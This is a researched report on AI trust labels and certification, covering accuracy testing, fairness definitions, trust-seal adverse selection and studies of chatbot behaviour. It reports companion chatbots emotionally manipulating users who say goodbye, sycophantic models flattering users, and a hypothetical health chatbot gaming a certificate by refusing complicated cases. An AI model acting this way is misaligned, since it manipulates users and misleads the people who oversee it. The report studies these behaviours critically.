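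Frequent testing would deal with this better than an audit every few years. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Many answers were accurate throughout, but some chatbots presented outdated facts as current, and a few changed their answers from one day to another. Full Fact set up the project because no independent body was systematically checking chatbots in the public interest. The label's criteria don't require this kind of testing. A provider must have a way to assess accuracy but doesn't have to use it before switching to a new model.

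### Labels that show performance

A label can still show performance. Energy labels give a figure for power use, and some people interviewed about the Swiss label wanted a similar figure for accuracy. Fischer and colleagues tried out such a label in interviews with 16 people who work with AI or are interested in it. Of the 16, eleven had at least basic experience training models, and only two were women. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and social media, and five were former colleagues.

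Each interviewee saw labels for two models that recognise what is in a photograph. The design resembled the European energy label, with an overall grade, coloured icons and four measurements.

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness (accuracy on distorted pictures) | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Energy for one run of the model | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
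| Time for one run | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

The model graded A is wrong more than a third of the time, and the model graded C is clearly more accurate. The grade combines all four measurements, and the A model uses much less energy. A buyer who took the A to mean "most often right" would choose the less accurate model. One interviewee asked how much weight accuracy and power use had in the grade, which the label didn't explain.

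Interviewees liked comparing models at a glance, and Fischer and colleagues counted more than 50 remarks about how the labels could help with decisions. But even this fairly expert group misread the labels. One person thought robustness meant the model rarely made things up, a problem that chatbots have but these models can't. Others asked what a green icon meant for them, or noticed the colours only when they saw the second label. Several thought the measurements were too technical for ordinary users, while the more expert interviewees still wanted to read the research papers.

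To keep the label simple but still offer detail, interviewees suggested a second page that explains the measurements, or an interactive version in which users set their own priorities. Either would help people willing to click, but probably not those who only glance at the logo.

Hardly anyone mentioned energy use when describing what they needed from AI, but after seeing the label they began to weigh energy use against accuracy. A label that lists encryption and backups but not accuracy might similarly draw attention away from wrong answers. The interviews can't show whether the label would have helped anyone choose a better model, and the general public may react differently.

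Accuracy was easy to put on these labels because both models do the same job on the same photographs, each with a known correct answer. A symptom checker is similar enough for the method to work. Its label could show how many emergencies it misses and how many people it sends to a doctor unnecessarily, along with the test date and model version. The provider could repeat the test whenever it changed the system. A general-purpose chatbot would need separate figures for health, law, news and every other subject people ask about, and few users would read a label that long.

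## Fair interaction, bias and manipulation

The last of the Digital Trust Label's four headings, fair user interaction, covers how a service treats its users. The table below includes six of its seven criteria and leaves out criterion 42 because it is mainly about accuracy. The table also includes criterion 25, which is about fairness although the Swiss Digital Initiative put it under reliability.

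| Criterion | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Access | Give all potential users access without discrimination |
| 38 | Deceptive design | Keep the interface free of manipulation and of anything that invites over-reliance; announce milder nudges |
| 39 | Addiction | Not design the service "to exclusively cause user addiction"; explain addiction risks during set-up |
| 40 | Age | Check users' ages if the service is illegal for under-18s |
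| 41 | Notice | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, why the service uses it, and what its risks and limits are |
| 43 | Bias in content | Make and document "best efforts" to stop personalised content from reinforcing harmful biases, stereotypes or misinformation |
| 25 | Fairness reviews | Have policies for reviewing its systems against "standards of fairness and non-discrimination" |

Criteria 39 and 40 are very easy to meet. Hardly any service exists "exclusively" to cause addiction, since even a slot-machine app offers some entertainment, so criterion 39 in practice requires little more than a notice. Criterion 40 doesn't apply to a chatbot that teenagers may legally use, however unsuitable it is for them.

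The foundation added criteria 25 and 43 in the 2024 update. It also extended criterion 38, which already banned deceptive design, to cover over-reliance and "anthropomorphism", or making software seem human.

### What "fair" can mean

An interface is fair if everyone can use it on the same terms. A decision has a fair outcome if it doesn't unjustly disadvantage a group. A service is free from manipulation if it doesn't trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A loan app could let anyone apply, explain everything plainly and use no tricks, yet still turn down reliable borrowers from poor districts.

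The criteria under this heading deal mostly with the interface and manipulation. Fair outcomes come up mainly in criteria 25 and 43, which require policies and efforts but set no standard for results. But most people probably think of outcomes when they read "fair", and few of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed said the heading meant what they had expected.

### Why fair outcomes are hard to certify

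Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a bank for a loan. Half of the applicants in A would repay, but only a fifth of those in B would. In both groups, the bank's AI system approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved and wouldn't repay | 10 | 16 |
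| All approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

Whether this system is fair depends on the definition. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) compares several definitions for software that rates criminal defendants. For loans, error rate balance requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they are in, and that the same holds for people who wouldn't repay. The system meets this definition. It fails predictive parity, which requires approved applicants to repay equally often in both groups. The bank approves 50% of A and 32% of B, so the system also fails statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates.

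Each definition has some merit. A reliable borrower in B can fairly ask for the same chance of approval as a reliable borrower in A, and this system gives her that chance. But half of the bank's loans in B default, so the bank has a reason to treat approved applicants from B with more suspicion, perhaps by charging them more.

The bank can't adjust the system to meet both error rate balance and predictive parity. Let p be the share of a group who would repay and V the share of approved applicants who repay. Let T be the system's approval rate for people who would repay and F its approval rate for those who wouldn't. Chouldechova shows that these four numbers always fit the equation

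F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × T

If V and T are the same in both groups but p differs, F must differ too. To raise V to 80% in group B while still approving 80% of its reliable borrowers, the system would have to approve only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% of the people in B who wouldn't repay, compared with 20% in A. An unreliable applicant from A would then be four times as likely to get a loan as one from B. If the bank instead equalized approval rates by approving 50 people from each group, at least 30 of the 50 in B wouldn't repay, because only 20 people in B would.

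Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. In each group, a score of 70% should mean that 70% of the people with that score repay. The average score of people who would repay should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who wouldn't. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups repay at the same rate. Meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those two cases. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including when a loan officer assigns them.

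Both papers respond to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of black and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. Both sides could be right, because with reoffending rates that far apart, Northpointe's claim could be true only if the tool's error rates differed between the groups.

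Criterion 25 refers to standards of fairness without choosing any, so a provider can pick whichever definition its system already meets. An auditor may also have trouble checking the result. The bank knows how many approved applicants repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have, so it can't calculate error rates properly unless it lends to some people the system would reject. A group's low repayment rate may also come from past unfairness, for example if lenders charged its members higher interest.

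A better criterion would require the provider to state which definition of fairness it uses, explain why, and publish the results for each group. People would still disagree about which definition is right, and the right one may depend on the use. Chouldechova notes that statistical parity suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

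A chatbot often makes no such decision, so bias there means worse answers for some users. An auditor could send the same question under different names or in different dialects and compare the answers. Criterion 43 requires policies to keep outputs fair but doesn't require this test. Its "best efforts" wording applies only to personalised content, and a provider could argue that an ordinary answer isn't personalised.

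### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They are a hard case for criterion 38 because people use them precisely for their human qualities.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply was manipulative. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a selfie, and some described the chatbot physically holding the user back. PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish, a wellness app, to none.

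In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed because they expected to enjoy it. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

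The "one more thing" message worked best and drew the fewest objections. Only 4% of those who continued after it reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those whom the chatbot had "grabbed" by the arm. An extra minute and a half does little harm in itself, and the participants were paid and had no prior relationship with the chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion every night might lose far more time or learn to ignore such messages.

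Criterion 38 names "toying with emotions" as a banned technique, so an auditor has grounds to fail an app that does this. An auditor could catch most of these apps by saying goodbye to the chatbot a few dozen times. But the criterion applies to "service interfaces", and most of the techniques it lists come from websites, where the manipulation is in buttons and menus. An auditor who looked only at the screens would miss what the chatbot writes. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that would close this gap by covering manipulation through language, whether or not the developer intended it.

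Taken literally, the ban on anthropomorphism is too broad, because it would exclude all six apps, including Flourish. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions eased loneliness, and lonely people can benefit from a trustworthy product as much as anyone else. A narrower rule would let a chatbot be warm but forbid it from claiming that it needs the user or suffers when the user leaves.

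### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. It can arise unintentionally. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's in Charge?*, developers commonly train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

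Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how common this is and how it affects people. They gave 11 leading models several thousand descriptions of personal situations and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

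Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a supportive or disapproving reply. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a supportive or disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows how the ratings of people who got sycophantic responses differed from those of people who got disapproving ones.

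| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only agreeing with them.

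Neither the warm, human-like style nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed how participants judged the conflict. A provider could therefore remove every human-like feature from its chatbot to satisfy criterion 38, and disclose that it is an AI to satisfy criterion 41, without reducing the effect of sycophancy. Criterion 38 also forbids designs that encourage over-reliance, which flattery arguably does, but it doesn't list flattery as a technique. Criterion 41 might be more useful, because it requires the provider to describe the system's inherent risks. A strict auditor could insist that sycophancy be included, though the notice would help only if users heeded it.

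How much harm sycophancy does is less certain than how common it is. The experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may be because disapproval made people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, it found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The live chats were also limited because nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been right.

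Ibrahim and colleagues did find a small effect on social satisfaction over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or to no AI, and asked those with an AI to discuss personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. By the end, the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

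### Harms that users don't report

Surveys of concerns can't detect harms that people enjoy or don't notice, and people often enjoy sycophancy without noticing it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled versions of an AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

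Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 scenarios. Participants readily spotted a chatbot that pretended to have authority or pried into their private lives. They often missed flattery and excessive politeness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain then tested four versions of one model. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. But when 200 people each discussed political questions with one of the four versions, they found the accurate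 version the least respectful and the least satisfying.

This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The discussions were about matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so participants had little chance to notice which version was more accurate. The accurate version may also have seemed cold. But a company that relied on user ratings would have had good reason to drop the accurate version.

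Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues (two of the four work at Anthropic) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

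A label based only on users' concerns would therefore leave out some of the harms that users most need someone else to check for. Its owner could add criteria until everyone said it covered their concerns, and it might still not mention sycophancy. For the same reason, the share of Swiss respondents who said the Digital Trust Label addressed their concerns (55.3%) doesn't measure how well the label protects them from manipulation.

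The Swiss label partly avoids this problem because experts wrote it, and they banned manipulative design, a concern that few Americans mention when Pew asks why AI is risky. But the catalogue doesn't include sycophancy, and the experts don't seem to have had it in mind.

An auditor could test for sycophancy. Naveed and Fain used 1,591 pairs of stories in which the two sides of a conflict each give their own account. The model with no special instructions told both sides that they weren't at fault in 25% of the pairs, compared with 63% for the most sycophantic version and 19% for the accurate one. Sometimes neither side is to blame, so the ideal figure isn't zero. But a label could require providers to publish the figure for each new model, and the auditor wouldn't have to decide who was right in any of the conflicts.

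### Whether experts should overrule users

A serious objection to letting experts add criteria that users haven't asked for is that people are entitled to want comfort more than criticism. A minority of participants in the study by Shi and colleagues recognised a reply as manipulative but still accepted or even preferred it because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining. Sharma and colleagues, though worried about AI's influence on people, also hold that values are personal and that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

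Experts can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues treat greater willingness to apologise as the better outcome, but someone leaving an abusive partner may need to hear that they have nothing to apologise for. None of the experts who reviewed the label's 2024 catalogue was listed with a consumer organisation, so they had no obvious claim to speak for users.

This objection is strongest when users know what they are getting. Many people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues didn't, because they mistook agreement for objectivity. Telling them how often a chatbot sides with whoever is asking would correct that mistake and leave the choice to them. Sharma and colleagues also found users who had sent AI-written messages and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In such cases, an expert who objects agrees with the user's own later judgement.

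A ban on manipulative goodbyes needs even less justification, because the user has just said that they want to leave. Many people would keep flattery if asked, so a ban on it seems less defensible than publishing a figure for how much each chatbot flatters, which still lets people choose a flattering one.

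## Whether labelled products are in fact better

A label can guide people well only if the products that carry it deserve more trust than the products that don't. Even an audit that turns away more bad products than good ones doesn't guarantee this, because the result also depends on who applies for the label.

### How a label can end up on worse products

Suppose a market has 1,000 AI products, half of them sound. Of the 500 sound products, 20% apply for a label and 90% of those pass the audit, so 90 get it. Of the 500 unsound products, 40% apply and 50% of those pass, so 100 get it. Only 90 of the 190 labelled products (47%) are then sound, compared with 50% of all products and 51% of unlabelled ones.

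A label may attract unsound providers more than sound ones, just as bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones. Economists call this adverse selection. An unsound provider has no good reputation to rely on, while a well-known company with satisfied customers gains less from an audit that costs tens of thousands of francs. But the cost can also deter unsound providers, because a company with poor procedures has more to put right before the audit.

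*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives the general condition that a label is evidence that a product is sound only if sound products get it more often than unsound ones. In the example, 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of sound products get the label, compared with 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of unsound ones. The share of sound products in the market doesn't affect this comparison. If 90% of all products were sound, 89% of the labelled ones would be.

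Each row of the table changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Sound products with the label | Unsound products with the label | Share of labelled products that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| All sound applicants pass | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Sound products apply as often as unsound ones (40%) | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 25% of unsound applicants pass | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| The law requires every product to take the audit | 450 | 250 | 64% |
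| 5% of unsound applicants pass | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If every sound applicant passed, labelled products would only be as likely to be sound as products in the market as a whole. They would be more likely to be sound if fewer than 45% of unsound applicants passed, or if more than about 22% of sound products applied. But if 40% of unsound applicants passed, 53% of labelled products would be sound, which is only three percentage points above the market, and few people would change their choice over that. An issuer can't do much about who applies, so to make its label worth looking for, it has to fail most of the unsound products that do.

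### What happened with website seals

In the late 1990s websites began to display seals certifying how they treated visitors' personal data. The best known came from TRUSTe, an American organisation. Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, compared TRUSTe's members with other popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

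| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. In terms of Edelman's condition, 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy ones. The seal therefore gave visitors no reason to feel reassured, though it was no cause for alarm either, since nearly 95% of the sites that had it were trustworthy.

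Sites that collect email addresses or offer downloads can fail SiteAdvisor tests that don't apply to simpler sites, and TRUSTe's members tended to be sites of this kind. When Edelman compared them only with similar sites, the association between membership and failing the tests was weaker but still statistically significant.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) disputed his conclusion when he first published it, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. It added that one of the four bad members he had named was on its list only because of a database error. Removing that site from the count barely changes the result. Harsh tests wouldn't explain the gap either, unless they were harsher on TRUSTe's members than on other sites.

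TRUSTe also said that every site had to change something before it got the seal. If so, the seal may have improved each site even though the sites with the seal, as a group, remained worse than average. Edelman's data can't show what those sites would have been like without it. The improvement matters to the companies and regulators, but someone choosing between two websites needs to know which is better now.

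A more serious difficulty is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe tested for different things. TRUSTe's rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could send its users large amounts of junk mail and keep the seal. Edelman answers that users take a seal as a sign of good business practice in general, without studying the rules behind it. The study therefore mixes the problem of untrustworthy applicants with that of criteria that missed what people cared about. The second problem could affect the Digital Trust Label even if only excellent companies applied.

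Edelman also asked how a seal could survive if sites that carried it were less trustworthy, since users should learn to ignore it and companies should stop paying for it. He suggests that users learn slowly and that later members benefit from the reputation of the first ones. By his figures, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These shares cover all members, while the 5.4% covers only those among the most popular sites. The 1998 figure means little, because 28 sites would include no untrustworthy ones more than a third of the time even if the true rate were 3.4%. The rise after 2000 is harder to attribute to chance, but Edelman had to judge sites by their current behaviour and assume that they had behaved the same way earlier.

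#### The missed checks

In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and its chief executive said the company regretted falling short of its own standards.

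The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000. That is less than $200 for each missed check, while Edelman puts the price of the seal at up to $7,999 a year. The case shows that an issuer could skip many checks for seven years without users noticing. It doesn't show that the unchecked sites were bad, because the agency's complaint was about what TRUSTe had told the public.

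The Digital Trust Label has also passed from a non-profit to a company, SGS. SGS's page for customers doesn't mention the two quality checks, though there is no evidence that it has missed any. In other ways the label is more like BBBOnLine, the Better Business Bureau's seal, than TRUSTe. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, whereas TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. BBBOnLine's members did better than average in Edelman's data, though three bad sites out of 287 are too few to rule out luck. The detailed reviews led to a backlog, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the scheme to new applicants.

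Nobody appears to have compared holders of the Digital Trust Label with similar services that lack it, and there may be too few holders for a useful comparison. Edelman examined 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal and found 50 bad ones. At the same rate, he would have expected to find about one among 20 holders.

### An experiment with AI "lemons"

"Lemon" is American slang for a car whose faults the buyer discovers too late. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof argued that if buyers can't tell lemons from good cars, they will pay only an average price, which drives the owners of good cars out of the market. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, applied the idea to AI in an experiment with 330 people. (Erlei also led the experiment in which people bid for a privacy label.)

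Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether a bank should approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or choose one of ten AI systems to decide for them. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. A correct decision earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents. A new set of ten systems appeared every round, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

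Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, and others also saw an accuracy score for each system. All the good systems and a third of the lemons had a high score. The high-scoring lemons represent AI that does well on a standard test but fails on new cases because its training data was poor.

Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a perfectly rational participant who wants to earn as many coins as possible. This participant uses an AI system whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time. The figures in the table follow from the study's design.

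| Lemons among the ten | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Accuracy of a system with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 87.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 67% | 65% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 25% | 34% |

With three lemons, a rational participant uses the AI whether or not the scores are visible. With six, they use it only if the scores are visible, and with nine, they don't use it at all.

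Showing participants the scores, called partial disclosure in the study, helped them get about 1.2 more decisions out of ten right with three lemons and 0.8 more with six, enough to make up for a doubling of the number of lemons. With nine lemons the gain was about 0.3, which could be chance. Participants didn't use AI more often when they saw the scores, but they avoided more of the lemons when they did use it.

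Participants' use of AI was still far from rational. Across the groups with and without scores, they handed 60% of decisions to AI when there were three lemons, although they should nearly always have done so. With nine lemons, they handed over 33%, although they should have made every decision themselves. Another group faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty. That group used AI for only 58% of decisions.

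The market with nine lemons shows a limit of Edelman's condition. The high score easily met the condition, since all the good systems had one and only a third of the lemons did. Yet three out of four systems with a high score were lemons. If most products are bad, even an honest label that is better than nothing can appear mostly on bad products.

The experiment probably makes labels look more useful than they would be in a real market. A system that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question is much worse than a coin toss. Few real products are that bad, so a label that helps buyers avoid poor products would help them less. Every system in the experiment also had to show its score, whereas a real provider with a poor product can choose not to apply for a label.

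### What a missing label means

In the experiment, a product with a low score was always a lemon, but a product without a pass-only label may have failed its audit or never been audited. Those two groups are very different in the example at the start of this section.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Failed | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Never applied | 400 | 300 | 57% |

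The auditors' most useful finding is which 110 products failed, but a label given only to products that pass doesn't show this. Users see 810 products without a label, 51% of them sound, and can't tell which ones failed the audit.

In theory, if providers can prove their quality at no cost, the best will do so, then the next best will to stand apart from the rest, and soon only the worst will stay silent. Erlei and colleagues review why this often fails in practice. Sellers reveal their strengths selectively, bury or delay bad news, or make their products hard to compare. For example, makers of healthy food tend to use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. Compulsory labels, by contrast, shift what people buy. An AI audit also takes money and staff time, so a small company with an excellent product may have a good reason not to have the label.

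An issuer could publish the names of products that fail. This would deter unsound providers much more than sound ones, because in the example unsound providers expect to fail half the time and sound ones only one time in ten. It would therefore improve the mix of applicants as well as inform users. But the issuer would lose customers, and companies might insist on a private trial audit first.

### Why auditors check documents

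How many unsound products pass depends largely on what the auditor examines. Many of the Digital Trust Label's criteria require a policy, a notice or a procedure, and there are practical reasons for that. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a company has a policy for reviewing accuracy, but they may disagree on whether its chatbot's advice about chest pain was good enough, and a company that fails on such a judgement can dispute it. Reading documents also takes less time than testing a product and reveals fewer trade secrets, and the findings remain valid after software updates.

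In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried out one of the most detailed catalogues, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, on a real system. Two of the three work at Know Center, the research centre behind the Austrian seal. The system was part of an art installation that changes a film according to the emotions it detects in a viewer's face. The system's developers had published the code but had since moved on to other work.

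Autischer and colleagues examined two of the catalogue's six areas in depth. They found that the system's reliability could be certified after more testing and better documentation, but that certifying its fairness would take major work, because nobody had properly analysed whether it was biased or said which groups it should be fair to. The catalogue was thorough but slow to use, and some of its questions were nearly the same. All of them were about documentation rather than the code itself, so the catalogue would be almost impossible to use on a project that had only code. They also note that documents alone might be enough for a certificate.

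The documents revealed a real fault, because a developer who has never looked for bias is unlikely to have removed it. But a company that wanted the certificate could have supplied the missing analysis in a few weeks, and the auditor would then have had to judge whether the system was fair or only well described. The attempt is good evidence of what the catalogue requires, but it covered only one small, abandoned system, and the researchers had to guess which version of the model the installation used, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary audit would turn out.

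Documents can still separate good providers from bad ones if bad providers find them hard to produce. A record of twelve monthly backup tests is hard to produce without doing the tests, whereas anyone can copy a fairness policy from the internet. If an audit checks only documents that are easy to write, unsound products can pass as often as sound ones, and the share of labelled products that are sound then depends on who applies. In the example, if both kinds passed at 90%, 180 unsound products and 90 sound ones would have the label, so only a third of labelled products would be sound.

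Some researchers want to replace trust in documents with mathematical proof. Cryptography might let a developer prove that its model scored 90% on a certain test without handing the model over. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that such methods simplify messy governance problems so that a computer can handle them, and that dishonest developers can exploit what the simplification leaves out. Proof of a test score, for example, would be no help if the test didn't resemble what customers ask. The paper criticises cryptographic and statistical methods, not audits by people, and calls for better verification. But an auditor who confirms that a policy exists can make a similar mistake, since even a real policy may have little to do with how the product treats its users.

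### Certifying results instead

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, Digital Trust Council, July 2026) compares ten existing schemes and standards, none of which requires evidence that a product benefits the people who use it. The ten include the Swiss Digital Trust Label, the only one the paper rates as strong at giving buyers a signal they can recognise. The paper proposes certifying results. It distinguishes "responsible" AI, which is about a company's internal processes, from "trustworthy" AI, which is about effects that outsiders can verify.

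Their alternative has several tiers, like the LEED certificates for green buildings, which have four levels and give partial credit. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already have, and each higher tier would require stronger proof of good results in real use. The certifiers would have no ties to the AI industry and would keep checking products after release.

If it worked, this would directly address the weakness in the example, because the provider of an unsound product can copy a policy more easily than it can achieve good results. Tiers would also give excellent providers more reason to apply.

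Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections to certification. The first is that nobody can measure results yet. They reply that the leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. The second is that regulation would be better. They say that laws set a minimum and arrive late, and that certification can work alongside them. The third, which they take most seriously, is that buyers may not care, so they want public purchasers, investors and insurers to ask for the certificate. SOC 2, an audit standard for data security, spread this way when large companies began to demand it from suppliers.

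The first reply is the least convincing. Test results and governance records are mostly the kind of evidence that Papakonstantinou and colleagues call insufficient, so the lowest tier might look much like existing labels. Showing that a product benefits people requires comparing its users with people who don't use it. For a symptom checker, that means something close to a medical trial, repeated when the model changes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that measures of benefit are immature and expect to raise the requirements as the measures improve.

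Providers can also distort results once a certificate depends on them. Erlei and colleagues mention that public report cards in healthcare changed how healthcare providers behaved, but also led some to select their patients by risk. A health chatbot could similarly improve its record by refusing to answer anyone with a complicated illness. A certifier would have to count the people the chatbot turned away as well as those it helped.

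## How labels change trust

People need a label when they can't test an AI system's security or accuracy themselves. They have to rely on a person or organisation that has done the testing, so they judge whoever vouches for the product rather than the product itself. This is usually easier, because one familiar organisation can vouch for hundreds of unfamiliar products.

The organisation named on the label may not be the one that did the checking. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the certifier, which awards the certificate, from the assessor, which examines the product. In one of its examples, a government agency certifies a company's AI system and a consulting firm assesses it. A shopper who trusts the agency is also relying on the consulting firm, probably without knowing its name.

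### A label as a shortcut

For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study for the British government, the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy held online focus groups with 35 people, who each took part in two 90-minute sessions a week apart. Participants said they rarely asked whether a product was safe before using it. They relied on whether they knew the brand, whether friends used the product, how well made it looked and whether it had a mark they recognised, such as the lion on British eggs or the financial regulator's stamp. They knew that financial firms were regulated but not how, and they had little wish to find out.

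One woman said she wouldn't visit a website without a padlock symbol because it wasn't secure. The padlock means the connection is encrypted, which is useful, but a fraudulent shop's website can have a padlock too.

For most participants, knowing that an AI product had a certificate was enough to trust it. The exceptions were products that seemed very safe or very risky. Participants already trusted face recognition on their phones without a certificate, while many wouldn't use even a certified self-driving car until they had seen other people do so. For the two uses in between, personalised healthcare and lesson planning, participants tended to argue about whether AI should do the job at all, which no certificate can settle. A label may therefore be decisive for fewer products than participants' general approval of labels suggests.

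### Experiments with conflicting results

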